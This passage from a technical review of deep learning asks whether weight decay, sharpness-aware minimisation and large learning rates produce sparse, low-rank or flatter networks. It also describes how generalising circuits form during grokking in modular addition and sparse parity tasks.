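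Rank doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, but it doesn't measure sparsity either, since a hundred copies of one neuron have low rank without being sparse. Rotating the coordinates between an attention head's value and projection matrices, with the rotation applied to one matrix and undone in the other, changes neither the function nor the squared norm, but it can turn a matrix full of zeros into one with none. The squared penalty therefore doesn't encourage few connections in these matrices, even when it encourages low rank. A low-rank attention head also implies nothing about the number of neurons in the MLP blocks.

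Sparsity and low rank may still go together in practice. Yunis found that keeping only the largest weights in a network approximately preserves the top singular vectors of its weight matrices, which are the directions the matrices stretch most.

The most convincing test would be to train networks that differ only in weight decay, delete the smallest weights from each until its loss rises by a fixed amount, and compare how many weights remain. The same procedure works for neurons. If the networks start from different losses, a fair comparison would prune them to the same final loss, since a poor model can be easy to prune simply because it does little. The compression experiment by Andriianov and colleagues is a test of this kind for rank, and ordinary weight decay did poorly in it.

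## Does training for flat minima produce sparser networks?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the rank of a network's features in most settings where researchers have measured it, and large learning rates often leave fewer neurons active. Both methods favour flat regions, but they also change the size of the weights and the path training takes. Flatness may therefore not cause these effects, and in one small model it favours less sparse solutions.

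### SAM lowers the rank of features

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's feature rank as the smallest number of perpendicular directions that account for 99% of the variance in the layer's outputs on thousands of examples. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change this rank.

They trained ResNet-18 on three image datasets, with and without weight decay, and measured the rank partway through the network. (In the last block, the rank tends towards the number of classes whatever the training method.) The rank fell steadily as SAM's radius ρ grew. This trend depended on data augmentation (randomly cropping and mirroring the training images), and weight decay alone was not enough to reveal it.

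The reductions were usually moderate. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAM lowered the rank from 412 to 346 halfway through the network and from 680 to 617 at the end. The largest fall among the ImageNet models was 47%, in a bigger vision transformer. The rank rose in only one case, from 301 to 477, three-quarters of the way through MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention.

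Lower rank did not always mean lower test error. With adaptive SAM, a variant that adjusts for the scale of the weights, a ResNet's test error on CIFAR-10 first fell from 7.29% to 6.38% as the rank fell from 5,048 to 4,699. A larger radius reduced the rank further, to 4,383, but raised the error to 10.64%.

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues also tested whether low rank alone improves performance. They trained a pair of networks to match images with captions and forced the final features through a narrow linear layer. The matching error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction but rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM reduced the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore regard low rank as a useful side effect of SAM, not the reason it generalises better.

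### How SAM switches neurons off

In a small ReLU network, part of each SAM update pushes active neurons towards zero. Take half the squared error on one example, with error r = f − y, so that the gradient of the loss is r∇f. For a small radius, SAM's update is approximately a gradient step on

L + ρ‖∇L‖ = ½r² + ρ|r|‖∇f‖

In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, ‖∇f‖² is the sum of aₖ² + vₖ²‖x‖² over the active neurons, where aₖ is a neuron's activation and vₖ its output weight. This weighted count of active neurons also gives the Hessian's trace when the network fits the data exactly.

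The extra penalty ρ|r|‖∇f‖ affects a neuron's input weights wⱼ in two ways. Its gradient through |r| points the same way as the ordinary gradient, so it acts like a larger learning rate. Its gradient through ‖∇f‖ is ρ|r|aⱼx/‖∇f‖, because raising wⱼ·x raises aⱼ by the same amount when the neuron is active. A step of size α therefore changes the neuron's pre-activation, wⱼ·x, by a further

−αρ|r|aⱼ‖x‖²/‖∇f‖

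This change is never positive, and it is largest early in training, when the error is large.

It is also proportional to the activation, so on a single example it would shrink the activation without bringing it to zero. But it can turn the neuron off on a different example. Suppose wⱼ·x is 5 on one input and 0.02 on another, the two inputs have an inner product of 1, and αρ|r|/‖∇f‖ is 0.01. A step on the first input lowers the pre-activation on the second by 0.05, to −0.03. The neuron is now off on the second input, and steps on that input can't turn it back on because its gradient there is zero.

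Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues observed this kind of pruning in a 100-neuron network trained on 20 examples labelled by a three-neuron network. They used SAM for the first half of training and ordinary SGD for the rest. SAM reduced the feature rank from 19 to 4 (at a stricter threshold of 99.99% of the variance). At the largest radius, only 10 of the 100 neurons were active on any training example. Training directly on the penalised loss above had the same effect.

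The parameter norm rose as SAM's radius grew, so SAM did not remove neurons by shrinking the weights, the way weight decay would. In this network, the derivation and the experiment both support the idea that flatness leads to fewer neurons.

### Skip connections and attention

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker in deep networks. In a ResNet-18 whose blocks end in a ReLU, SAM at a radius of 0.6 left 77% of the neurons in the last block active, compared with 100% without it. A neuron counted as active if it reached 5% of the layer's maximum on at least one training example. But the rank and the number of active neurons followed slightly different trends, so pruning can't be the only cause of the lower rank.

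In many other architectures, including most transformers, each block adds its output to a running total through a skip connection, and no ReLU follows the addition. An inactive neuron then adds nothing to the total, but it doesn't set any entry of the total to zero. In a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, SAM did not reduce the number of active neurons. Instead, the attention layers raised the rank of the running total less than they did under ordinary training. SAM also lowered the rank of the text features when Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues froze the text network and trained only one linear layer on top of it, even though that layer has no neurons to switch off. SAM's effect on rank is therefore much more general than its effect on the number of active neurons.

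### Simpler networks with the same trace

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, argue that SAM can favour the simpler of two networks even when both are equally flat. They used Wen, Li and Ma's task of multiplying the first two entries in a list of 1s and −1s. They constructed networks that use the first C entries and have one neuron for each combination of signs, so 2^C neurons in total. The task needs only four neurons, so the rest are redundant.

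Every network in the family has exactly one active neuron on each example. With the best scaling, they all have a Hessian trace of about 11.1, the same as the rule and the lookup table that Wen, Li and Ma compared. They differ in how many examples share a neuron. Chang and Khanna measure this with coherence, which is high when different examples contribute curvature in the same directions.

Coherence affects whether training can stay at a minimum. SGD uses a different batch at each step, and whether a small displacement from the minimum shrinks or grows depends on how the batches' curvatures line up. Chang and Khanna approximated the loss as quadratic and found that the simpler networks in the family are more stable under SGD, and that SAM widens the difference.

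This preference can't come from low curvature. The trace is the same for the whole family, and the simpler networks are sharper when measured by the largest eigenvalue, because their shared directions concentrate the curvature. With 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue is roughly 1.6 if they are split evenly among four neurons and about 0.11 if each example has its own neuron.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Chang and Khanna trained two-layer networks with SGD and with SAM at several radii, and defined effective rank as the number of directions needed for 90% of the features' variance:

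| Training | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Coherence | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 52.0 | 6.8 | 134 | 6.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 48.4 | 6.2 | 121 | 6.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 90 | 6.0 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 29.1 | 3.8 | 66 | 5.6 |

SAM nearly halved both measures of sharpness but lowered the effective rank by only about 9%. It also halved coherence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SAM favours coherent solutions. SAM generalised badly in Wen, Li and Ma's networks with biases. A stability analysis can identify the minima where training can stay, but training may never reach the simplest of them.

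### How large learning rates create useful noise

A large learning rate can stop the loss from falling without making training diverge. Suppose a model squares its single weight θ to fit a target of 1, with loss ¼(1 − θ²)². Gradient descent makes the update

θ ← θ + αθ(1 − θ²)

The curvature at the minimum θ = 1 is 2. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/α, where α is the learning rate, so here α must be below 1. With α = 1.2, θ ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, on either side of the minimum.

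Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that this bouncing matters because it keeps SGD noisy. They show that SGD is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent on labels perturbed by random noise, with variance proportional to the loss. This noise vanishes near an exact fit but stays roughly constant while the loss is stuck at some level.

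A diagonal linear network is a linear model in which each coefficient is a product, b = uv, as in the earlier two-weight example. If z is the learning rate times the gradient with respect to b, one step changes u to u − zv and v to v − zu. This multiplies u + v by 1 − z and u − v by 1 + z. Suppose the coefficient doesn't help fit the data, so z is just noise and equals 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. One step with z = 0.1 and one with z = −0.1 together multiply both u + v and u − v by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. After a thousand such pairs of steps, u + v and u − v, and hence u and v, are at 0.004% of their original size. When a coefficient does help fit the data, the gradient restores it.

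Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues conjecture that in ReLU networks the noise similarly shrinks the output's gradient with respect to each weight. That would favour neurons that are active on few training examples. They tested the idea without weight decay by keeping the learning rate high for different lengths of time before lowering it.

Experiments on DenseNets, a type of deep image classifier, measured the average share of distinct, non-zero activations, counting a group of highly correlated neurons as one. In the last block, this share was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. Test error fell along with the share, but the experiments leave open whether one caused the other.

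### When large steps lead to denser solutions

Full-batch gradient descent with large steps also bounces but lacks SGD's random noise, and Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues found that it generally doesn't reach the sparsest solution in diagonal linear networks. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) attributes two competing tendencies to gradient descent: one towards small norm, usually studied with very small steps, and one towards low sharpness, caused by the learning rate.

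*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) gives an example in which the second tendency works against sparsity. A diagonal linear network has to map two inputs, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), to the same target, 3.1. It can use the third coefficient alone or the first two together. The table gives the lowest possible sharpness for each fit when the loss is half the mean squared error.

| Coefficients | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
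|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3.1) | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| (2.19, 2.19, 0) | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The denser fit is flatter by the largest eigenvalue, but the sparse fit is flatter by the trace. Gradient descent is stable only where the largest eigenvalue is below 2/α, where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.3 this limit is about 6.7, which allows training to settle at the sparse fit, but at 0.4 it is 5, which rules that fit out. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, the network ended up closer to the sparse fit at 0.3. At 0.4 it was forced into a flatter region, where it used the first two coefficients more and was less sparse.

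Large steps also affect sparsity before training settles. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − z², whatever the sign of z. Shrinking this difference makes training behave more like the lasso, but the difference shrinks most for the coefficients with the largest gradients, which are often the ones a sparse solution needs. The smaller the difference, the stronger the implicit penalty on that coefficient. A second effect, which Sanyal and colleagues call drift, depends on the sign of z and can either offset this penalty or add to it. Drift builds up early, while the gradients keep the same sign, and mostly cancels once training starts to oscillate.

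Neither gradient descent nor SGD with large initial steps accurately recovered the sparse solution to a problem with 48 examples and 768 coefficients, of which only four were non-zero. A modified update that shifted the penalty onto coefficients with small gradients came much closer. The SGD result contrasts with that of Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, possibly because the large steps lasted for only 5% of training, compared with 10–50% in the earlier work. Sanyal and colleagues also tracked their two quantities in the attention layers of a vision transformer, but they treat the results as only suggestive because they used just three training configurations and an optimiser that their theory doesn't cover.

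### Is flatness responsible?

A convincing test would compare trained networks with the same loss and parameter norm but different curvature, and then networks trained by different methods but with the same curvature. None of these studies does this. In one experiment with three-layer networks, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues brought every run to the same training loss, and the runs with longer large-step phases still had fewer active features. Training loss therefore can't explain the difference, but the runs were not matched for norm or curvature. Chang and Khanna matched the trace only in networks they constructed by hand.

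Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues made the most extensive recent comparison in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They trained image classifiers on data with a misleading shortcut, such as digits whose colour usually matches the label. They scored each network by deleting 10% to 90% of its neurons or filters and averaging the share of test accuracy that remained. The scores are for ResNet-18, at the most favourable value of each setting. The lowest scores were all between 0.25 and 0.30.

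| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Digits beside objects | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Adaptive SAM | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

On two of the three datasets, networks trained with adaptive SAM, the only method here that explicitly optimizes for flatness, were less prunable than networks trained with a large learning rate. That would be surprising if flatness were the main reason large learning rates make networks more prunable. But the runs were not matched for curvature, so adaptive SAM may not have produced the flattest networks.

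Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on growing weights. Large steps quickly increase the weights and outputs, so the network becomes very confident in its early, shortcut-based predictions. The few examples that contradict the shortcut then have a very large loss and dominate the gradient, which disrupts the parts of the network that rely on the shortcut. Granziol found that large weights and a low loss tend to flatten the landscape under cross-entropy, so flatness could be a by-product of this process.

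SGD noise can also reduce the number of distinct neurons through a mechanism that doesn't rely on flatness. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with weight decay and added noise. As the noise level tends to zero, the trained neurons line up along a finite number of directions. The upper bound on that number depends on how many ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs, so the bound can far exceed the number of examples.

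Sparse activations, where few neurons are active, may not explain why large learning rates help. As Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate, test accuracy and prunability began to improve at rates too low to make activations sparser. They conclude that sparse activations are an effect of large learning rates, not the reason the networks generalise better or withstand pruning.

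## Does weight decay lead to flatter minima?

Weight decay leads to flatter minima in some networks and sharper minima in others, because the architecture determines how curvature depends on the size of the weights. The learning rate also limits curvature, so weight decay may slow a network's approach to that limit without changing its final curvature.

### Smaller weights with the same fit

The table compares weight settings that fit equally well but have different norms. The first three models have one training example and half the squared error as the loss. Their Hessians have only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are equal.

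| Model | Change in weights | Squared norm | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product uv, target 1 | (10, 0.1) → (1, 1) | 100.01 → 2 | 100.01 → 2 |
| Sum w₁ + w₂, target 2 | (0, 2) → (1, 1) | 4 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Sum of two four-weight products, target 2 | products (1.1, 0.9) → (2, 0) | 8.0 → 5.7 | 8.0 → 11.3 |
| Layer followed by normalisation | all weights halved | falls to a quarter | rises fourfold |

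For a product of two weights, the trace and the squared norm fall together as long as all inputs have the same scale. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) cites a similar result for products of two matrices, where the solutions with the smallest norm are also the flattest, as measured by a scaled version of the trace. The norm of the whole network is what matters, because *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that the largest eigenvalue can be arbitrarily high if one layer's weights are small enough, much as in the rescaled ReLU networks of Dinh and colleagues.

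*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a linear model with two weights on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The model fits the example within about 10 steps, with weights near (0, 2). Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. The model generalises without the loss around it becoming any flatter, because the Hessian of a linear model's squared loss is the same for all weights.

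When normalisation follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights w by a positive constant c leaves the loss unchanged, so L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides twice gives c²H(cw) = H(w), where H is the Hessian. Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature in every direction.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent with learning rate α can settle only where the curvature is below 2/α. If the loss along some direction is ½hx², the curvature is h and each step multiplies x by 1 − αh. When h is above 2/α, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and leaves x further from it.

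*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that under full-batch gradient descent, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue tends to rise to about this limit, 2/α, and then hover there. The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the hovering is called the edge of stability. If the learning rate drops, the eigenvalue rises again until it reaches the new, higher limit.

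At the edge, the oscillation lowers the curvature, which keeps training from diverging. If the curvature h depends on another weight, y, then the loss ½h(y)x² has a slope of ½h′(y)x² along y. Gradient descent therefore moves y towards lower curvature, and moves it faster when x is large. Once h drops below 2/α, the oscillation dies down and the curvature can rise again.

A squared-weight penalty of strength λ′ adds λ′ to the loss's curvature in every direction. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) therefore derive a limit of 2/α − λ′ on the curvature of the original loss. With α and λ′ both at 0.02, the limit falls from 100 to 99.98. By this calculation, weight decay should hardly affect the final curvature.

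Curvature also rises in large language models. Kalra and colleagues estimated it at checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by finding the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss, and dividing 2 by that rate. This estimate fell early in training, then rose for the rest of pretraining as the learning rate decreased. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also observed an early fall in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Later in training, smaller batches led to wider basins. But neither study varied weight decay, so they don't show whether stronger decay reduces curvature in language models.

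### Curvature that stops below the limit

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, varied the weight decay in a small fully connected network and a small convolutional one. They trained both on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, excluding the weight decay penalty's contribution.

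Stronger decay slowed the rise in curvature in both networks. The convolutional network's curvature still reached about 2/α but then oscillated less. In the fully connected network, decay above a critical strength made the curvature level off well below the limit. With α and λ′ both at 0.02, it settled near 80 instead of the predicted 99.98, consistently across six random seeds.

Their explanation depends on how the weights line up with the direction in which curvature increases. Let S be the largest eigenvalue and ∇S its gradient with respect to the weights θ. For very small steps,

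rate of change of S = −∇L·∇S − λ′ θ·∇S

The term −∇L·∇S is progressive sharpening, which is positive for most of training. The other term is the direct effect of decay. If θ·∇S is positive, enlarging all the weights would increase the curvature, so shrinking them reduces it. When this reduction cancels progressive sharpening before S reaches 2/α, the curvature levels off below that value. Saether and colleagues measured both terms and found that this happened in the fully connected network under strong decay, but not in the convolutional one. They don't explain why the architectures differ.

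The alignment θ·∇S is easy to calculate in simple cases. In a plain ReLU network with K weight matrices and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output's gradient by c^(K−1). If we ignore the part of the curvature that depends on the remaining errors, S is multiplied by c^(2K−2), which gives

θ·∇S = (2K − 2)S

This is 4S for three matrices and zero for a linear model. In a fully normalised network it is −2S, so decay pushes the curvature up. These values describe only the direct effect of shrinking the weights. Gradient steps then have to restore the fit, which can raise the curvature again, as happens in the model with four-weight products.

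Saether and colleagues' theory predicts that the oscillations vanish when the curvature levels off early, but in their experiments the loss still increased on some steps. They ran each network until its curvature stabilised, so the runs were not matched for training loss. Strong weight decay can leave a network with larger errors, which may explain part of the lower curvature.

### Normalised networks

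In normalised networks, the increase in curvature can push training towards flatter solutions because of the edge of stability. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) measures flatness by spherical sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue after the weights have been rescaled to a norm of 1. The ordinary largest eigenvalue is the spherical sharpness divided by ‖w‖². Since the ordinary eigenvalue can't stay above 2/α for long, where α is the learning rate, the spherical sharpness can't stay above about 2‖w‖²/α. At a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the norm from 2 to 1 lowers this limit from 80 to 20.

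Decay therefore shrinks the weights, which raises the ordinary curvature to the edge of stability. Shrinking them further then forces training towards solutions with lower spherical sharpness. Lyu and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent approximately follows a path that reduces spherical sharpness when it is near a smooth set of minima and the learning rate and decay are small enough.

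In one experiment, a normalised VGG-11 fitted all its CIFAR-10 training images after about 680 steps, with a test accuracy of 69.1%. Over roughly 47,000 further steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, after which accuracy reached 84.3%. The effect disappeared when either weight decay or normalisation was removed. In another experiment, a normalised model was trained to fill in a rank-2 matrix from 32% of its entries. As spherical sharpness fell, the rank of the model's solution also fell, and its test error dropped from 1.12 to 0.013.

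In that experiment, weight decay, flatness and low rank go together only when flatness is corrected for norm. Measured by the uncorrected largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, weight decay made the networks sharper as they approached the edge of stability.

Decay also affects the norm at which the weights settle. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, notes that the gradient g of a normalised layer is perpendicular to its weights w, so gradient steps lengthen the weight vector while decay shortens it. The two balance when

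‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ′/α)

The gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖ and the curvature to 1/‖w‖². If the direction of the weights stays the same, quadrupling the decay therefore doubles the ordinary curvature at this balance. Lowering the learning rate also raises the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm. Defazio uses this effect to explain why the gradient norm more than doubled late in the training of a 120-million-parameter language model.

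### Weight decay and the noise in SGD

Weight decay can also lead to flatter minima through its effect on the noise in SGD. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, using image classifiers trained for many epochs. Without decay, such a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights, and the noise falls with the loss. Decay combined with a large learning rate prevents this.

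D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, once the noise is averaged out, training behaves as if it were minimising

L + (λ′/2)‖θ‖² + ασ²‖J‖²

Here σ is the scale of the noise and ‖J‖² is the average squared length of the outputs' gradient with respect to the weights. For an exact fit under squared loss, ‖J‖² is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so the extra term would favour flatness. Under the cross-entropy loss used in these experiments, ‖J‖² is only related to the trace.

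They tested the conjecture by training ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and averaging the weights over recent steps. ‖J‖ fell steadily as the product of learning rate and decay increased, but test error was lowest at a product of about 0.005. The final norm doesn't explain the gains in accuracy, since runs with different initial learning rates could end with the same norm and training loss but different test errors.

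However, the pattern in ‖J‖ depended on how training ended. In an experiment with fixed decay, networks whose training ended with a low learning rate showed the opposite trend to networks with averaged weights. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate and removing decay changes the noise, and therefore the solution that training tends to reach. Flatness can also depend on how the noise is distributed, not only on how much there is. In the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), SGD reaches the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction, and uneven noise leads to sharper solutions.

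Language models usually train on most of their text only once, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that decay affects this kind of training differently. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, training and test loss were nearly equal even without decay, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Decay instead kept the weights small, which made each step larger relative to them. A model without decay followed the same loss curve when the researchers adjusted its learning rate to match the relative step size, α/‖θ‖.

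That match required 32-bit arithmetic. The adjusted run diverged in bfloat16, a less precise number format common in language-model training. Weight decay also prevented divergence in a separate bfloat16 experiment with longer inputs. These results are reasons to use weight decay in language models, but not evidence that it leads to flatter minima.

### Drifting along a valley

Weak decay acts mostly after the network has fitted its data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training has two phases as the decay strength λ′ tends to zero. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until they reach a connected set of minima. After a time of order 1/λ′, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In gradient descent with learning rate α, that time is about 1/(αλ′) steps, or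 100,000 steps for α = 0.01 and λ′ = 0.001.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, very small steps and a smooth set of minima on which the non-zero curvatures stay above some positive bound. It also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay, so it does not cover classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly. The drift approaches points where no small move along the set reduces the norm, but other points in the set may have a smaller norm.

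Boursier and colleagues illustrated the drift with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with half its entries hidden. Their model quickly fitted the visible entries with a solution of much higher rank. Much later, all but three of the solution's singular values decayed towards zero, and the model recovered the hidden entries.

At each moment, the weights move in a direction in which the loss has zero curvature, but the curvature in other directions can change along the way, so the theorem doesn't imply that the curvature falls. The theorem applies to the first three models in the table. The drift makes the product of two weights flatter, leaves the linear model's curvature unchanged and makes the sum of four-weight products sharper.

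This distinction matters for Xu's (2026) claim, in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, that weight decay selects flat directions and so favours flat solutions. Xu trained small transformers on two tasks: tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and translating commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Every run with strong decay generalised late, after fitting its training data, and no run without decay did.

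Xu identified the direction that dominated five successive updates of the attention weights, and split the movement along it into the parts due to the gradient and to weight decay. Before generalisation, the gradient supplied 97.6% of the update energy (a measure based on squared movement) in the bracket task and 88.7% in the command task. At generalisation, its share dropped to 5.3% and 0.2%, and decay supplied the rest. In the bracket task the gradient's share later returned to 87%, so lasting compression by decay is clear only in the command task.

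In the bracket network that generalised, the curvature along the dominant direction was 0.078, and small moves along it barely changed the output. The network's norm could evidently also change a great deal while it continued to do the task. When Xu trained it further with the original decay, it reached a norm of 15.3 and a test accuracy of 98.2%. Without decay, the norm grew to 40.4, but accuracy was still 97.3%.

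These results fit the two-phase theorem. Weight decay shrinks every weight, and the gradient opposes this only where the change would raise the loss, so the weights end up moving in flat directions. This doesn't show that they reach a flatter minimum. Xu contrasts the curvature of 0.078 with a value of 1.84 in a network that had only memorised, but the two values come from different directions as well as different networks. All the directions Xu examined in the generalising network were flat, but there were at most five of them in a network with about 150,000 weights, too few to determine the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue.

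Other grokking experiments suggest the opposite. Fan and colleagues found that the low-loss basin shrank as networks generalised on modular arithmetic, and curvature can rise after generalisation even while the local learning coefficient falls. An experiment testing whether weight decay leads to flatter minima would have to track the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue while the weight norm falls and the training loss stays fixed.

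## What happens to circuits when a network stops memorising and generalises?

In small networks trained with weight decay, a generalising circuit can form gradually while training accuracy is already perfect. Weight decay then removes the weights that stored individual examples. The remaining circuit has a smaller norm than the memorised solution and often fewer active parts, but their number depends on the architecture, optimiser and random seed.

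### Adding numbers as angles

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers modulo 113 by turning them into angles. The same method works for a smaller sum, 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2 because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

At frequency 1, each number n becomes n sevenths of a full turn, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the angle for 2. Each candidate answer's score is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the summed angle. The cosine is largest when the difference is zero, so 2 gets the highest score.

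The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, are not far behind. At frequency 2 every angle doubles, which moves the neighbours further away:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

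Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Doubling the scores at frequency 1 would have increased it to only 0.75. The network for sums modulo 113 also needs several frequencies. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

The network can't add angles directly, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine and combines them using two identities:

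cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines. The attention and MLP layers multiply them, and the output matrices compute the scores.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the five main frequencies in the scores, the test loss fell by 70%. When they removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing. The network therefore depends on these frequencies, and the rest of the computation slightly harms its performance.

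### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

Two measures show when the circuit forms. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores contain only the five main frequencies. The excluded loss is its training loss with those frequencies removed. A memorised solution is spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them raises the loss only slightly. If the excluded loss rises during training, the network has begun to rely on the circuit.

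Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorising without using the circuit. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming. The sum of squared weights also fell, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed.

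The test loss dropped suddenly only in the clean-up phase, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the sum of squared weights also fell sharply. By then the circuit already gave good answers, but the memorising weights were still adding errors on new sums. Once the circuit fitted the training data, those weights no longer reduced the training loss enough to offset the penalty on their size, so weight decay removed them. The embedding and output matrices became sparse in frequency, concentrated on only a few, while most of the neurons stayed in use.

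Weight decay may also help the circuit form. In a run without it, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the network didn't build the circuit, though other studies have seen grokking without weight decay. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also make the network generalise. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights never did, even though it pushes more weights to zero than weight decay does. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the Fourier circuit has to spread its computation over many neurons, which such a penalty discourages. But they tried only strengths of 1, 10 and 100, so a weaker penalty might have worked.

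Features can improve while the training loss barely changes, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) show in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. "Flat" here describes the loss over time, not the curvature of the landscape. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had chosen in advance. Training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The share of variation in hidden activations that depended only on the sum of the inputs rose from about 2% to 12%.

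Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also periodically fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training examples. This layer reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did, so the network had useful features well before it made good use of them. The result may not carry over to ordinary optimisers, because theirs takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat.

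Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. They also point out that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For example, they can't compute a network's restricted loss until they know which frequencies it will use.

### A few neurons take over

On some tasks the generalising circuit is sparse in neurons too. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied sparse parity, where each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, which the network has to identify. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay. To count the neurons in use, they deleted neurons in order, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and looked for the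 smallest set that still gave all the same predictions as the full network.

The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise. The final subnetworks in five runs had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Until shortly before the transition, these neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Then their norm grew rapidly while the norm of the others slowly decayed. Uniform shrinkage can't produce this pattern, so the result is better evidence of sparsity than a count of weights below a fixed threshold.

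Merrill and colleagues suggest that the eight-neuron networks use one neuron for each combination of the three signs, and they found a similar construction with six neurons. Four neurons are enough, but none of the runs produced a solution that small.

A small parameter norm gives no reason to find it. Let X be the sum of the three relevant inputs. Their product is then exactly

1.5·max(0, X − 1) − 0.5·max(0, X + 1) − 1.5·max(0, −X − 1) + 0.5·max(0, 1 − X)

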